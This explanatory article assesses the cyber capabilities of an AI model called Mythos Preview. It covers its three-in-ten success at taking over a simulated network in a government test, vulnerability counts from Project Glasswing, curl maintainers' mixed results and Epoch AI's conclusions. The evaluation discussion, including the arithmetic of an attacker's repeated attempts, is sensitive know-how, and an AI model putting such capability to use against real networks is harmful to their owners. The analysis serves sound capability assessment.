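Average scores may also hide danger because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can take over a simulated network called Cooling Tower, which requires a long series of steps. Mythos Preview took it over completely in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. An attacker who could make five independent attempts at that success rate would have about an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). The defenders of a real network might detect the first attempt and shut the attacker out, so the figure applies only if a failed attempt doesn't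 prevent later ones.

The evidence on finding weaknesses comes mostly from real use, because the best models had nearly mastered every suitable benchmark Epoch AI knew of. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

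The programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses if someone had paid for a search on that scale. This weakens the apparently strong evidence that the model is more capable. The security company AISLE says even some small open models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

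The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The result suggests that the earlier tools were already good at finding weaknesses in code, but it doesn't suggest that Mythos Preview would find equally little in ordinary software.

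Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting weaknesses, but not clearly better at finding them on a fixed budget. The model may help more by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which weaknesses matter, which saves reviewers much of their time. To find out how much of the spring surge was due to the model, someone could give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget to search the same unexamined code, then have reviewers check the reports without knowing which model produced each one.
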